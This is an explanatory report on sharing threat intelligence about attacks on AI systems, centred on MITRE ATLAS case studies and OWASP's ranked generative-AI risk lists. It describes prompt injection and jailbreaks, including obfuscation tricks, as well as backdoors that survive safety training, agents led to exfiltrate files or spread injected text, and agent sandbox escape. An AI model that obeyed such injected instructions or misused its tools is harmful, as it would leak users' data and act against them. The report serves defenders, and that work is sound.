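# Sharing threat intelligence on attacks against AI systems: MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

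## What is threat intelligence, and what changes when the target is an AI system?

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers and their methods, analysed so that a defender can act on it. Companies and governments share it because an attacker who succeeds against one organisation will often try the same thing on others, so the first victim's discovery can protect the next. Organisations that run AI systems face the usual attacks on computers and also some newer ones, such as doctored training data or text that takes control of a chatbot. Two community efforts organise much of the public knowledge about these newer attacks. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with documented cases. OWASP publishes ranked lists of generative AI security risks and guides to dealing with them.

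MITRE is an American not-for-profit research organisation. It runs research centres for US federal agencies, which provide most of its money. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Membership fees, corporate sponsors and conferences fund the foundation. Neither organisation is a regulator. No law obliges a company to report an attack to either, and neither can penalise a company for ignoring its advice.

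### What defenders share

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes threat information from threat intelligence. Threat information is anything that might help an organisation protect itself. It becomes intelligence once someone has combined, interpreted or enriched it enough to support a decision. For example, a list of network addresses is threat information, and it becomes intelligence when someone adds which group used them, when and against whom.

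Defenders mostly exchange four kinds of information: indicators, techniques, vulnerabilities and incidents. An indicator is a specific trace of an attack, such as a file hash or a network address, that other defenders can search for. A technique is a named way of achieving a tactic, which is the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or carrying data out. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product, and the public CVE system gives each one an identifier. An incident is a single attack, shared as an account of what happened from start to finish.

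One of the guide's scenarios shows the differences. Criminals use the public attendee list of a financial conference to pick out corporate accounting staff and send them emails carrying malware, hoping to make unauthorised payments overseas. One company works out that all its targeted employees attended the same conference six months earlier. It contacts the organisers and other attendees' employers, and they share what they have found on a conference call. Suppose also, though the scenario doesn't say so, that the attachment exploits a flaw in a document viewer.

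| Object | In the phishing case | What a second company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The email's header details, the attachment's hash, the link in the text | Search its mail and network logs for the same traces and find machines that the malware has reached |
| Technique | Choosing finance staff from a public list and emailing them malware | Warn its accounting team, hold attachments from unknown senders, require a second approval for overseas payments |
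| Vulnerability | The CVE number of the flaw in the document viewer | Check whether it runs an affected version and install the fix |
| Incident | Whom the criminals chose, how far they got, what gave them away | Judge whether it is a likely next target and rehearse its response |

The guide describes this with a phrase from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security: "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". In a contrasting scenario, a retailer loses millions of card numbers and tells its customers, but does not release details of how the attack worked, and several other retailers fall to the same methods within weeks. Both stories are illustrations that explain why sharing could help, but they do not measure how often it does. Johnson and colleagues add that outside information has value only to the extent that the recipient is equipped to act on it. For example,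 a company that keeps no mail logs can do nothing with the hash.

### Why techniques outlast indicators

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group, with extensive technical data in the appendices. David Bianco, a security practitioner, noticed that defenders focused on the long list of domain names and paid little attention to the data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. That March he introduced the "pyramid of pain" on his blog. It ranks the things a defender can detect by how much trouble blocking them causes the attacker. Days later, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013) applied the pyramid to the successive stages of an attack.

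File hashes are at the bottom because they are the easiest to change. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated one. Network addresses are almost as easy to replace, since an attacker can rent thousands of hijacked machines or use a free anonymising service. A domain name is a little harder to replace because somebody has to register and host it. The distinctive marks that a tool leaves, such as an oddly punctuated browser name in its web requests, are further up. If defenders block those, the attacker has to work out what exposed the tool and fix it. An attacker who loses the whole tool has to find or write another and learn to use it.

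Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are at the top. A procedure is the detailed way one attacker carries out a technique. Bianco's example is pass-the-hash, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen password hash instead of the password. A defender who can recognise this in Windows logs catches it whichever tool the intruder uses, and the intruder has to learn a new way of working.

Bianco bases this argument on experience and offers no measurements for it. Acting on it also takes defenders more work. Sqrrl, which employed Bianco at the time, acknowledged in its post *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015) that most security tools are badly suited to techniques, and that analysts can recognise a technique only after piecing together the story of an attack. Sqrrl sold software for that problem, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the difficulty looks real.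 A hash can go straight into a blocking tool, while somebody has to write and test a detection for a technique. Bianco's ranking is still in use. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) starts from his claim in presenting a detection method from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques against conventional computer systems, works mainly at the top of the pyramid. Each technique has an identifier and is listed under the tactic it serves. Phishing, for instance, is T1566, under initial access. Two companies that would have described the conference emails differently can both record T1566, and a third can look up which groups use it and which defences apply. Version 20, released in October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, under 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). In announcing an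 advisory council for ATT&CK, MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations rated ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. The figure is old and comes from the catalogue's owner, though an independent analyst ran the survey.

### The main attacks on AI systems

A conventional catalogue has no natural place for attacks that exploit how a model learns from data or responds to input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, and the definitions below mostly follow it. NIST has since released a draft of a new edition (Hamin and co-authors, 2026), with comments due by 18 December 2026.

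In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. One study examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

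Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts or changes training examples. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary email until it began to reject legitimate messages. Large language models train on text from across the web, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

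Model extraction is the theft of information about a model, such as its architecture or parameters, usually by sending it queries and studying the answers. A related method is to train a copy of the model. Researchers built such a copy, called a shadow model, of Proofpoint's email protection system. They used it to learn what would get through, then used what they learned to get past the real product. Vassilev and colleagues class the case as evasion because the copy was only a means of getting past the system.

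Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user. Developers usually place their own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input, and the attacker writes input that overrides the system prompt. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) gives the example of the "grandma" attack, which uses a grandmother persona to coax a chatbot into producing harmful answers or malicious code. An attempt like this to get past a model's restrictions is called a jailbreak.

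In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or a document. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The user is often the victim. In one demonstration, researchers planted text that led a chatbot to persuade its user to reveal their name. The chatbot then sent the name to an address the researchers controlled.

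Supply-chain compromise reaches the victim through a component that someone else made, such as a dataset, a software library or a pretrained model. An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor in it and wait for others to build on it. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both further training on the new owner's data and additional safety training. A model is harder to check than open-source software, because people can often audit code but can't yet read a model's parameters in the same way.

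An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, so an injection can lead it to misuse those tools. Researchers have made models send a user's uploaded files to an attacker's web address. An email assistant could forward private messages to a stranger, or mail the malicious text to everyone in the contact list, spreading it like a worm. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as being in its early stages. The following January, NIST was still gathering basic material from the public through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

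Most of these cases are researchers' demonstrations. The altered phishing pages are the clearest exception, and they were also the least sophisticated technically.

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

An attack on AI targets an AI system, while an attack that uses AI can target anything. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK includes a campaign of the second kind, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Much of the response to an AI-assisted attack is familiar to defenders. For example, the mail logs and payment controls from the conference case still apply to a phishing email that a language model wrote. An injected instruction is an attack on AI, and responding to it involves changing the AI system.

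Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI overlap. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. Some people wore masks, which is an attack on AI that doesn't use AI, while others submitted deepfakes, which use AI to attack AI. Not every attack on a company's AI belongs in an AI taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform, of the kind any server might face, to conventional catalogues. ATT&CK is moving towards covering both categories, since MITRE describes the new techniques in version 20 as both "AI-focused and AI-enabled". An agent that does damage with no attacker behind it fits neither category well.

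### What conventional sharing handles badly

The text of an injected prompt belongs near the bottom of the pyramid with the file hash. A defender can copy, share and search for it, but an attacker can swap in synonyms, translate the prompt into a less common language, encode it in Base64 or Morse code, or split the revealing words into pieces, and the model may still follow it. However, researchers have found some strings that work whatever text surrounds them and that transfer from one model to another, and those are worth sharing. So is the web address to which an injection sends stolen data, an ordinary indicator that a firewall can block.

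Bianco's remedy was to move up and detect the technique, which is harder with AI. Pass-the-hash leaves a recognisable pattern in a log, but "text that changes what the model does" also describes much legitimate input. Evasion poses the same problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them. Sharing a name for the technique still helps a second organisation know what to test for, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to detect attacks.

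Reports about generative models are also hard to confirm. Cheah points out that outcomes are not reproducible across independent trials, so a recipient who tries a reported prompt once and sees a refusal has learned little. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, five attempts will all fail about 59% of the time, and the recipient needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. Attackers can also retry, so an attack with a low success rate can still be a threat. A useful report therefore has to include the model version, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes, none of which a defender needs to use a file hash.

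Attacks on AI systems may also lack a complete fix. A CVE entry is most useful when the vendor has released an update. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field, by using parameterised queries to keep commands separate from data. Cheah argues in an opinion piece that prompt injection exploits what the model is meant to do and is unlikely ever to be fully mitigable. Drawing on the research, Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude that current mitigations do not fully protect against indirect prompt injection, and that designers may do best to assume it will sometimes succeed. Defences against evasion have also failed, with one team circumventing 13 published ones.

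Some weaknesses around a model have ordinary fixes. If a chatbot leaks data by loading images from an attacker's site, its developer can stop it from loading them. When no fix exists, the recipient of a report has to change the system's design, for example by dividing the work among several models with different permissions so that the one reading untrusted text cannot send email. To choose a new design, the recipient needs to know what the compromised system could reach and which step let the attacker go further, and neither a prompt nor a CVE number contains that information.

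## How does MITRE ATLAS record an attack?

ATLAS records attacks in case studies. Each case study breaks one attack into ordered steps and links every step to a technique, so a reader can look up where else attackers have used the technique and which defences apply to it.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS started as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE produced with Microsoft and other organisations in 2020. ATLAS identifiers still begin with "AML", for adversarial machine learning. The first version was a set of pages in a public code repository. Its early cases included an attack on machine translation services and the poisoning of VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

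In June 2021, MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE copied 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, along with several techniques that the case studies needed. This made sense because an attacker trying to reach a company's model may well start by phishing an employee, as in any other break-in. The training company CyberDefenders points out in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* that security teams can use the links between the two catalogues to follow such an attack from ATT&CK into ATLAS.

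The remaining two tactics are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers how the attacker gets to the model. They might have full knowledge of its internals, send it queries, use a product built on it, or have access to where its sensors collect data. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack for a particular model, for example by poisoning it or by training a copy to practise on, as the researchers who copied Proofpoint's email protection system did. Some of this work happens on the attacker's own computers, where the victim has little chance of stopping it.

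ATLAS has 16 tactics today as well, but MITRE has rewritten most of them. The creation dates in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July 2026, suggest that MITRE replaced ten of the copied tactics with its own versions in January 2022, two in October 2023, one in April 2024 and the last, Lateral Movement, in October 2025. In ATT&CK, lateral movement means an intruder moving from one machine to another. The ATLAS version also covers moving into model registries, training pipelines and AI agents, which often have more permissions than an ordinary user.

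### What the records contain

ATLAS identifiers begin with AML.TA for tactics, AML.T for techniques, AML.M for mitigations and AML.CS for case studies. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and its identifier adds three digits to the end of the technique's. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is AML.T0002, and its sub-technique for datasets is AML.T0002.000.

These identifiers link the records. ATLAS lists each technique under the tactics it serves, and each mitigation with the techniques it helps against. A case study gives both a technique and a tactic for each step, since attackers can use the same technique for different purposes. In October 2021 MITRE also linked techniques back to the case studies by showing examples from them on each technique's page.

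A shortened version of the record for AML.T0002 looks like this:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| id | AML.T0002 | Lets other records and outside tools refer to the technique even if its name changes |
| name | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Gives people something to call it |
| description (shortened) | Attackers look in public sources for the software, data, settings or parameters behind a victim's AI | Explains the technique and links to related ones |
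| platforms | Predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI | Shows which kinds of system it applies to |
| maturity | Realized | Grades the evidence that the technique works |
| created / modified | 13 May 2021 / 27 May 2026 | Shows how old the record is and when MITRE last edited it |

The full description also explains what the attacker can do next. If the public files include part of the victim's actual model, the attacker can go straight to Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043). If they include only similar models or data, the attacker can use those to build a copy, which is Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005). The description also notes that a company that hosts the files itself may be able to see who downloaded them. The record contains no indicators that a defender could search for in a log.

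MITRE puts all the records in a single file, ATLAS.yaml, written in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read. MITRE's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data*, include a few lines of sample code that load the file and extract the tactics, techniques and case studies. The ATLAS website uses the same data. MITRE also converts it to STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat intelligence between machines, and to a format for the ATLAS Navigator, a tool for viewing the matrix.

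Tools that depend on the file may need updating when its structure changes. The sample code looks for techniques inside a list of matrices, but the July 2026 file puts them at the top level, arranged by identifier, so a program based on that code would need changes to read it. Copies of the data can also become outdated. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, has imported the techniques from MITRE, and one copy still describes attackers finding out where a victim uses "machine learning", where MITRE's current text has "AI". That difference is harmless, but an old copy may also lack newer techniques.

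### The three maturity levels

For its first four years ATLAS had no field to show whether a technique came from a laboratory or a crime. In September 2025 MITRE added one with three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked on a realistic AI-enabled system, either in a demonstration or in a red-team exercise, where friendly testers play the attacker.
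- **Realized:** a real attacker has used the technique in an incident involving an AI-enabled system.

A technique marked Feasible in this field may not have been observed in a real attack or shown in a realistic demonstration, so a MITRE fact sheet is slightly generous in describing ATLAS as based on both. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter on the website that uses the levels to help people prioritise. A company with little time could reasonably start with the Realized techniques.

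The levels don't measure how common a technique is, how often it succeeds or how much damage it does. One incident is enough for Realized, so a technique that attackers have used once gets the same level as one they use every day. Attackers may also be using a Feasible technique widely without anyone having noticed or reported it.

ATLAS has two reconnaissance sub-techniques for learning about a victim's AI from research papers. It grades the one that uses journals and conference papers Feasible, and the one that uses preprint repositories Demonstrated. The difference probably reflects which one someone has documented, since attackers who read preprints are unlikely to ignore the same papers in journals. A technique can also have a higher grade than its sub-techniques. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is graded Realized, but its sub-technique for acquiring datasets is graded only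 Demonstrated. A reader who checks only the main technique could therefore overestimate the evidence for the sub-technique.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

One of the older ATLAS cases, AML.CS0004, is a fraud against the Shanghai tax office. According to AVID (2023), an open database of AI vulnerabilities, two people got past the face recognition service that guarded the tax system, starting in 2018. They created a shell company, used the system to send invoices to supposed clients and fraudulently collected $77 million. AVID credits the account to a security team at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, so the public report came from a third party, not the tax office.

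The ATLAS record divides that story into eight steps. The table follows *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a page on PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data.

| Step | Tactic | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Got people's identity details and high-definition face photos from an online black market |
| 2 | Resource Development | Used the identities to register new accounts in the tax system |
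| 3 | Resource Development | Bought cheap, customised mobile phones |
| 4 | Resource Development | Obtained modified versions of Android and a virtual camera app |
| 5 | Resource Development | Obtained software that turns a photo into a video, with effects such as blinking |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Used the virtual camera app to show the video to the face recognition service |
| 7 | Initial Access | Fooled the service and logged in as the victim |
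| 8 | Impact | Sent the invoices |

A virtual camera app feeds a prepared video to other apps as if it came from the phone's camera. The blinking mattered because services like this one often check that the camera is showing a live person and not a photograph.

Each step has its own technique. For example, registering the accounts is Establish Accounts (AML.T0021), and buying the phones is Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001). The last two steps are Evade AI Model and Financial Harm. PromptRiskDB lists Consumer Hardware as Realized, with this case as an example. It lists no mitigations, which is unsurprising because a tax office can't stop criminals from buying phones.

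Only steps 6 and 7 involve the AI model, and half of the attack happened where the tax office couldn't have seen it. The tax office could have noticed something wrong with the new accounts, the video, the login or the invoices. Splitting the attack into steps makes this easier to see than a single label would. AVID classes the case as an adversarial example at the deployment stage, which is fair, but another tax office reading that label might conclude that it needs a better face recognition model. Steps 4 and 6 suggest another option, checking that the video comes from the phone's camera.

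The steps leave out a lot that a defender would want to know, including which face recognition product was used, how many attempts failed and how the fraud came to light. The date is also uncertain. AVID gives 2018 as the start of the scheme, while PromptRiskDB dates the incident to 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for the year. AVID labels its entry an ATLAS case study, so the two databases probably share one source, and AVID's date isn't enough to resolve the disagreement.

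### How the catalogue has grown

MITRE's release notes give the size of ATLAS up to September 2025. The November 2025 figures come from the security company Vectra AI, which attributes them to MITRE's changelog in *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE's data file supports one of them, since it dates the sixteenth tactic to late October 2025, but Vectra AI is the only source here for the others. For May 2026, the data file from MITRE (2026) has 101 techniques. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined in that release, and 57 case studies. In August 2026, EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gave the same totals and also reported 35 mitigations.

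| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 | MITRE, CyberDefenders, EC-Council |

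ATLAS gained 36 techniques and 20 case studies in the four years and three months to September 2025, then another 35 techniques and 24 case studies in the next eight months.

This doesn't mean attacks on AI increased at the same rate, because MITRE was also putting more work into the catalogue. In 2024 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up the Secure AI project, through which 16 companies contributed to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 case studies. Many of the case studies in ATLAS also don't describe crimes. Some are exercises, including one in which MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service (PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*), although CyberDefenders calls all 57 case studies real attacks.

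Much of the new material is about AI agents. The September 2025 release included techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. The release added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, nearly all of them about agents or the data they can reach. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, for example, an attacker plants text that the agent will treat as background information. One sub-technique covers text in the agent's long-term memory, which can affect later conversations, and another covers text that affects only the current thread. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation means getting an agent to send data out with its own tools, such as email. Other additions cover ways to find out which tools an agent has, what triggers it to act, and whether its settings or document stores contain passwords.

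MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. An attacker can do damage by getting an agent to use a sound tool, without having to break into a plugin as the old name suggested. In February 2026, according to a third-party reference page called *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE added techniques for publishing a poisoned agent tool and for escaping from an agent's isolated environment to its host computer. MITRE was also studying incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw that month, as Sundar (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

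MITRE used to update ATLAS about three or four times a year. By May 2026 it had moved to monthly releases, though a new release doesn't always bring new content. The May and July 2026 files both list 27 May as the date of the collection's last change, so the May counts may still be right. The Secure AI project also supported work on a knowledge graph, which lets people explore and search the links between records. Someone who runs a face recognition service could start from the Shanghai case, find the other cases that used Evade AI Model and see which mitigations apply. MITRE plans to use the graph as the source for an AI agent that will work with ATLAS data.

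ATLAS changes often, so many descriptions in circulation are out of date. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026) rates ATLAS the most comprehensive of the catalogues it reviews for threats to models and their supply chains. However, it gives ATLAS 14 tactics, which was probably the number between October 2023 and April 2024. EC-Council adds to the confusion by reporting 170 "techniques" where MITRE's file has 101, evidently because EC-Council includes sub-techniques. The page *MITRE ATLAS* carries a warning that its counts come mainly from Vectra AI and that readers should check them with MITRE.

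Tactic names can also cause confusion. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a September study of attacks on exposed language-model servers, lists a tactic called AI Attack Adaptation, which isn't in MITRE's July file. MITRE may have renamed its AI Attack Staging tactic since July. A citation to ATLAS is safest if it gives the identifier and the release.

### Who decides what goes in

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study, and Cunningham and Dotter describe new workflows that make this easier. MITRE also takes reports through its AI Incident Sharing initiative. The website automatically checks the format of an uploaded case study, but someone at MITRE has to judge whether the attack happened and whether the contributor picked the right techniques.

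Contributors often have a commercial interest in the attacks they report. iProov, which sells identity verification, announced that MITRE had accepted a scenario from its internal red team as a case study, as reported in Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*. In the scenario, an attacker uses software to replace the phone's live camera feed, much as the Shanghai fraudsters did. The Shanghai case shows that the danger is real, but iProov also benefits when banks worry about it, as Zenity does when companies worry about agents. These interests don't make the contributions wrong, but they do affect which attacks get written up. Companies that sell defences may also be among the few with the time and data to write case studies.

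MITRE arguably has too much control over how attacks are recorded. It edits ATLAS, contributes its own case studies and also runs ATT&CK. If MITRE overlooked a type of attack, defenders who use ATLAS as a checklist might never test for it. The 16 companies in the Secure AI project give some outside input, but five are banks and only one, Microsoft, is a leading developer of language models.

Cunningham and Dotter don't address this objection directly. Their post stresses the role of outside companies and the easier submission process, which should help new material get in but leaves the final decision with MITRE. The advisory council MITRE announced in 2026 is for ATT&CK. A similar council for ATLAS, or published reasons for rejecting submissions, would do more to answer the objection.

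If several groups ran separate catalogues instead of MITRE editing a single one, the same attack would soon have several numbers, and defenders would lose much of the benefit of a shared vocabulary. MITRE's data is public, so critics can see what it has changed and publish their own additions. But they would struggle to get others to adopt their numbering, so MITRE's choices would probably stand.

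## How does OWASP turn practitioners' experience into ranked risks and guides?

While MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATLAS, volunteers suggest, write up and vote on the risks in OWASP's lists. An OWASP Top 10 therefore mostly reflects what people who build and defend AI applications worry about, although the latest edition also draws on incident records.

### From a list to a project

The first list began in May 2023, when companies were adding language models to their products with little security guidance. Its founder, Steve Wilson, works for the security company Exabeam. He recalled in an interview with ReversingLabs, another security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

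The volunteers soon took on more than the list. According to OWASP's history, they published a checklist for heads of security in April 2024 and a guide to deepfakes that September. They started a group on AI agents in December and released a guide to red teaming in January 2025. The effort had been renamed the OWASP GenAI Security Project by the time IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* covered the change. The project now has eight working groups, which it calls initiatives. One is the Top 10 for LLM applications, and others cover threat intelligence, agents, data security and governance.

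In November 2024 OWASP (2024) reported more than 500 experts, 110 supporting companies and 5,500 members. The project's history gives higher numbers (600 experts, 130 companies and nearly 8,000 members) but dates them to "early 2024", which is probably a mistake for early 2025. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced that the project had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Most of them have presumably never written or voted on anything. OWASP puts the number of experts who contributed to the 2026 list in the hundreds.

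### How volunteers make a Top 10

The project starts by collecting candidate risks. In spring 2024, before the second edition of the LLM list, it surveyed practitioners about new risks. Wilson said in an article reposted by Malware News that the team wanted to hear about risks its data might be missing. The project then held brainstorming sessions and a vote. Volunteers wrote the entries and revised them based on feedback from people working on LLM security. An entry can have its own lead, who coordinates the writing.

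The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers AI agents, went through a similar process. More than 100 experts contributed over about a year, and outside reviewers included NIST and the European Commission, according to TechIntelPro's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI Security Risks Released by Experts*.

For the third LLM list, published in August 2026, the project supplemented its vote with records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. About 14% had too little detail, which left 6,639. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

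According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split because the list is built on consensus, which a single noisy year of data shouldn't override. The data's quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry when the data and the vote differ widely. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use.

### The LLM list since 2023

The table below gives the 2026 order, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports it, and each risk's rank in the earlier editions.

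| 2026 | Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals personal, confidential or proprietary data | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | The system has more power than its job needs, and a bad output does damage | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or component from someone else is flawed or compromised | 3 | 5 |
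| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model's behaviour | 4 | 3, as Training Data Poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone clone the model | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service |
| 7 | Misinformation | A person or another system acts on a plausible but wrong answer | 9 | 9, as Overreliance |
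| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Users extract instructions or other material that the developer meant to hide | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | – |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker corrupts or reads the store that the model retrieves documents from | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2, as Insecure Output Handling |

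The table omits two 2023 entries, Insecure Plugin Design (seventh) and Model Theft (tenth), because neither has its own entry in the later editions, even under a new name. Cloning a model through repeated queries now comes under Unbounded Consumption. The 2025 edition widened that entry from attacks that take a service down to include unexpected costs, which can be serious even if the service stays up.

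Practitioners requested both of the 2025 additions. Many developers had started using retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. They wanted guidance on securing it, so the project added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that software can find text with a similar meaning. The project also added System Prompt Leakage, because many developers had assumed that users couldn't see the system prompt and incidents had shown that they could.

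The 2026 edition broadened System Prompt Leakage to cover everything the developer gives the model that the user isn't meant to see, including retrieved policies and tool descriptions. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions an attacker plants in a system's long-term memory. Unbounded Consumption now also covers reasoning models, because a request that takes little effort to send can trigger a long, resource-intensive computation.

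Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency rose three, although Invicti and Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) both describe Excessive Agency's rise as the biggest on the list. Improper Output Handling fell five places even though the project widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent. A drop in rank therefore doesn't mean developers can relax about a risk.

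The numbering follows the ranking, so it changes with each edition. LLM07 was plugin design in 2023, system prompt leakage in 2025 and misinformation in 2026. "LLM07" without a year could therefore refer to any of these risks, whereas an ATLAS identifier keeps referring to the same technique.

### Do the votes measure concern or frequency?

A vote shows what practitioners worry about, and they may worry most about attacks that get a lot of attention. The 2026 data gives some support for this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

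Some guides to the list present its ranks as frequencies anyway. Superblocks advises companies to test first for prompt injection and information disclosure because they are the "highest-incidence risks by a wide margin", but the OWASP project's data contradicts this for prompt injection.

The project probably combined scores, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. It can't have simply taken a weighted average of ranks. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the record would then average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while a risk that came second in both, as information disclosure seems to have done, would average 2 and rank higher.

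OWASP replies that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This may well be part of the explanation, but the low count could have other causes. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, while prompt injection affects almost any application that reads untrusted text, so people may not think to file it. If an injection causes a data leak, the record may describe only the leak. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, something in the systems around the models is probably keeping the count low.

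The same reply would justify including any risk that practitioners fear but the record doesn't support. To test it, the project would need to know how many attempts the defences stopped, which a database of successful exploits doesn't show.

The incident record is biased because a database of AI harms will include many wrong answers that didn't involve an attacker, which may help explain why misinformation came so high. The list is also meant to rank risks by how critical they are, not how often they occur, so a rare attack that empties a customer database could reasonably rank above a common mistake that does little harm. Invicti thinks seventh place is still too low for misinformation because models' answers increasingly trigger actions in other systems, a view based as much on severity as on the data.

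Keeping most of the weight on the vote makes sense while the data is this patchy, though the data doesn't show that three-quarters is the right share. The list is more reliable for checking that a company has considered all ten risks than for deciding which to tackle first. The company's own systems and incidents are a better guide to that order.

### The list for agents

The LLM list treats the model as one component of an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers systems in which the model calls tools, keeps information between sessions and acts with some independence. OWASP published it on 9 December 2025 as the 2026 edition, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. In the announcement from OWASP (2025), Wilson said that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments that year and had brought a different class of threats.

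| Identifier | Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses, or lets someone else use, access it shouldn't have |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other agent that it relies on is compromised |
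| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that an attacker has supplied or influenced |
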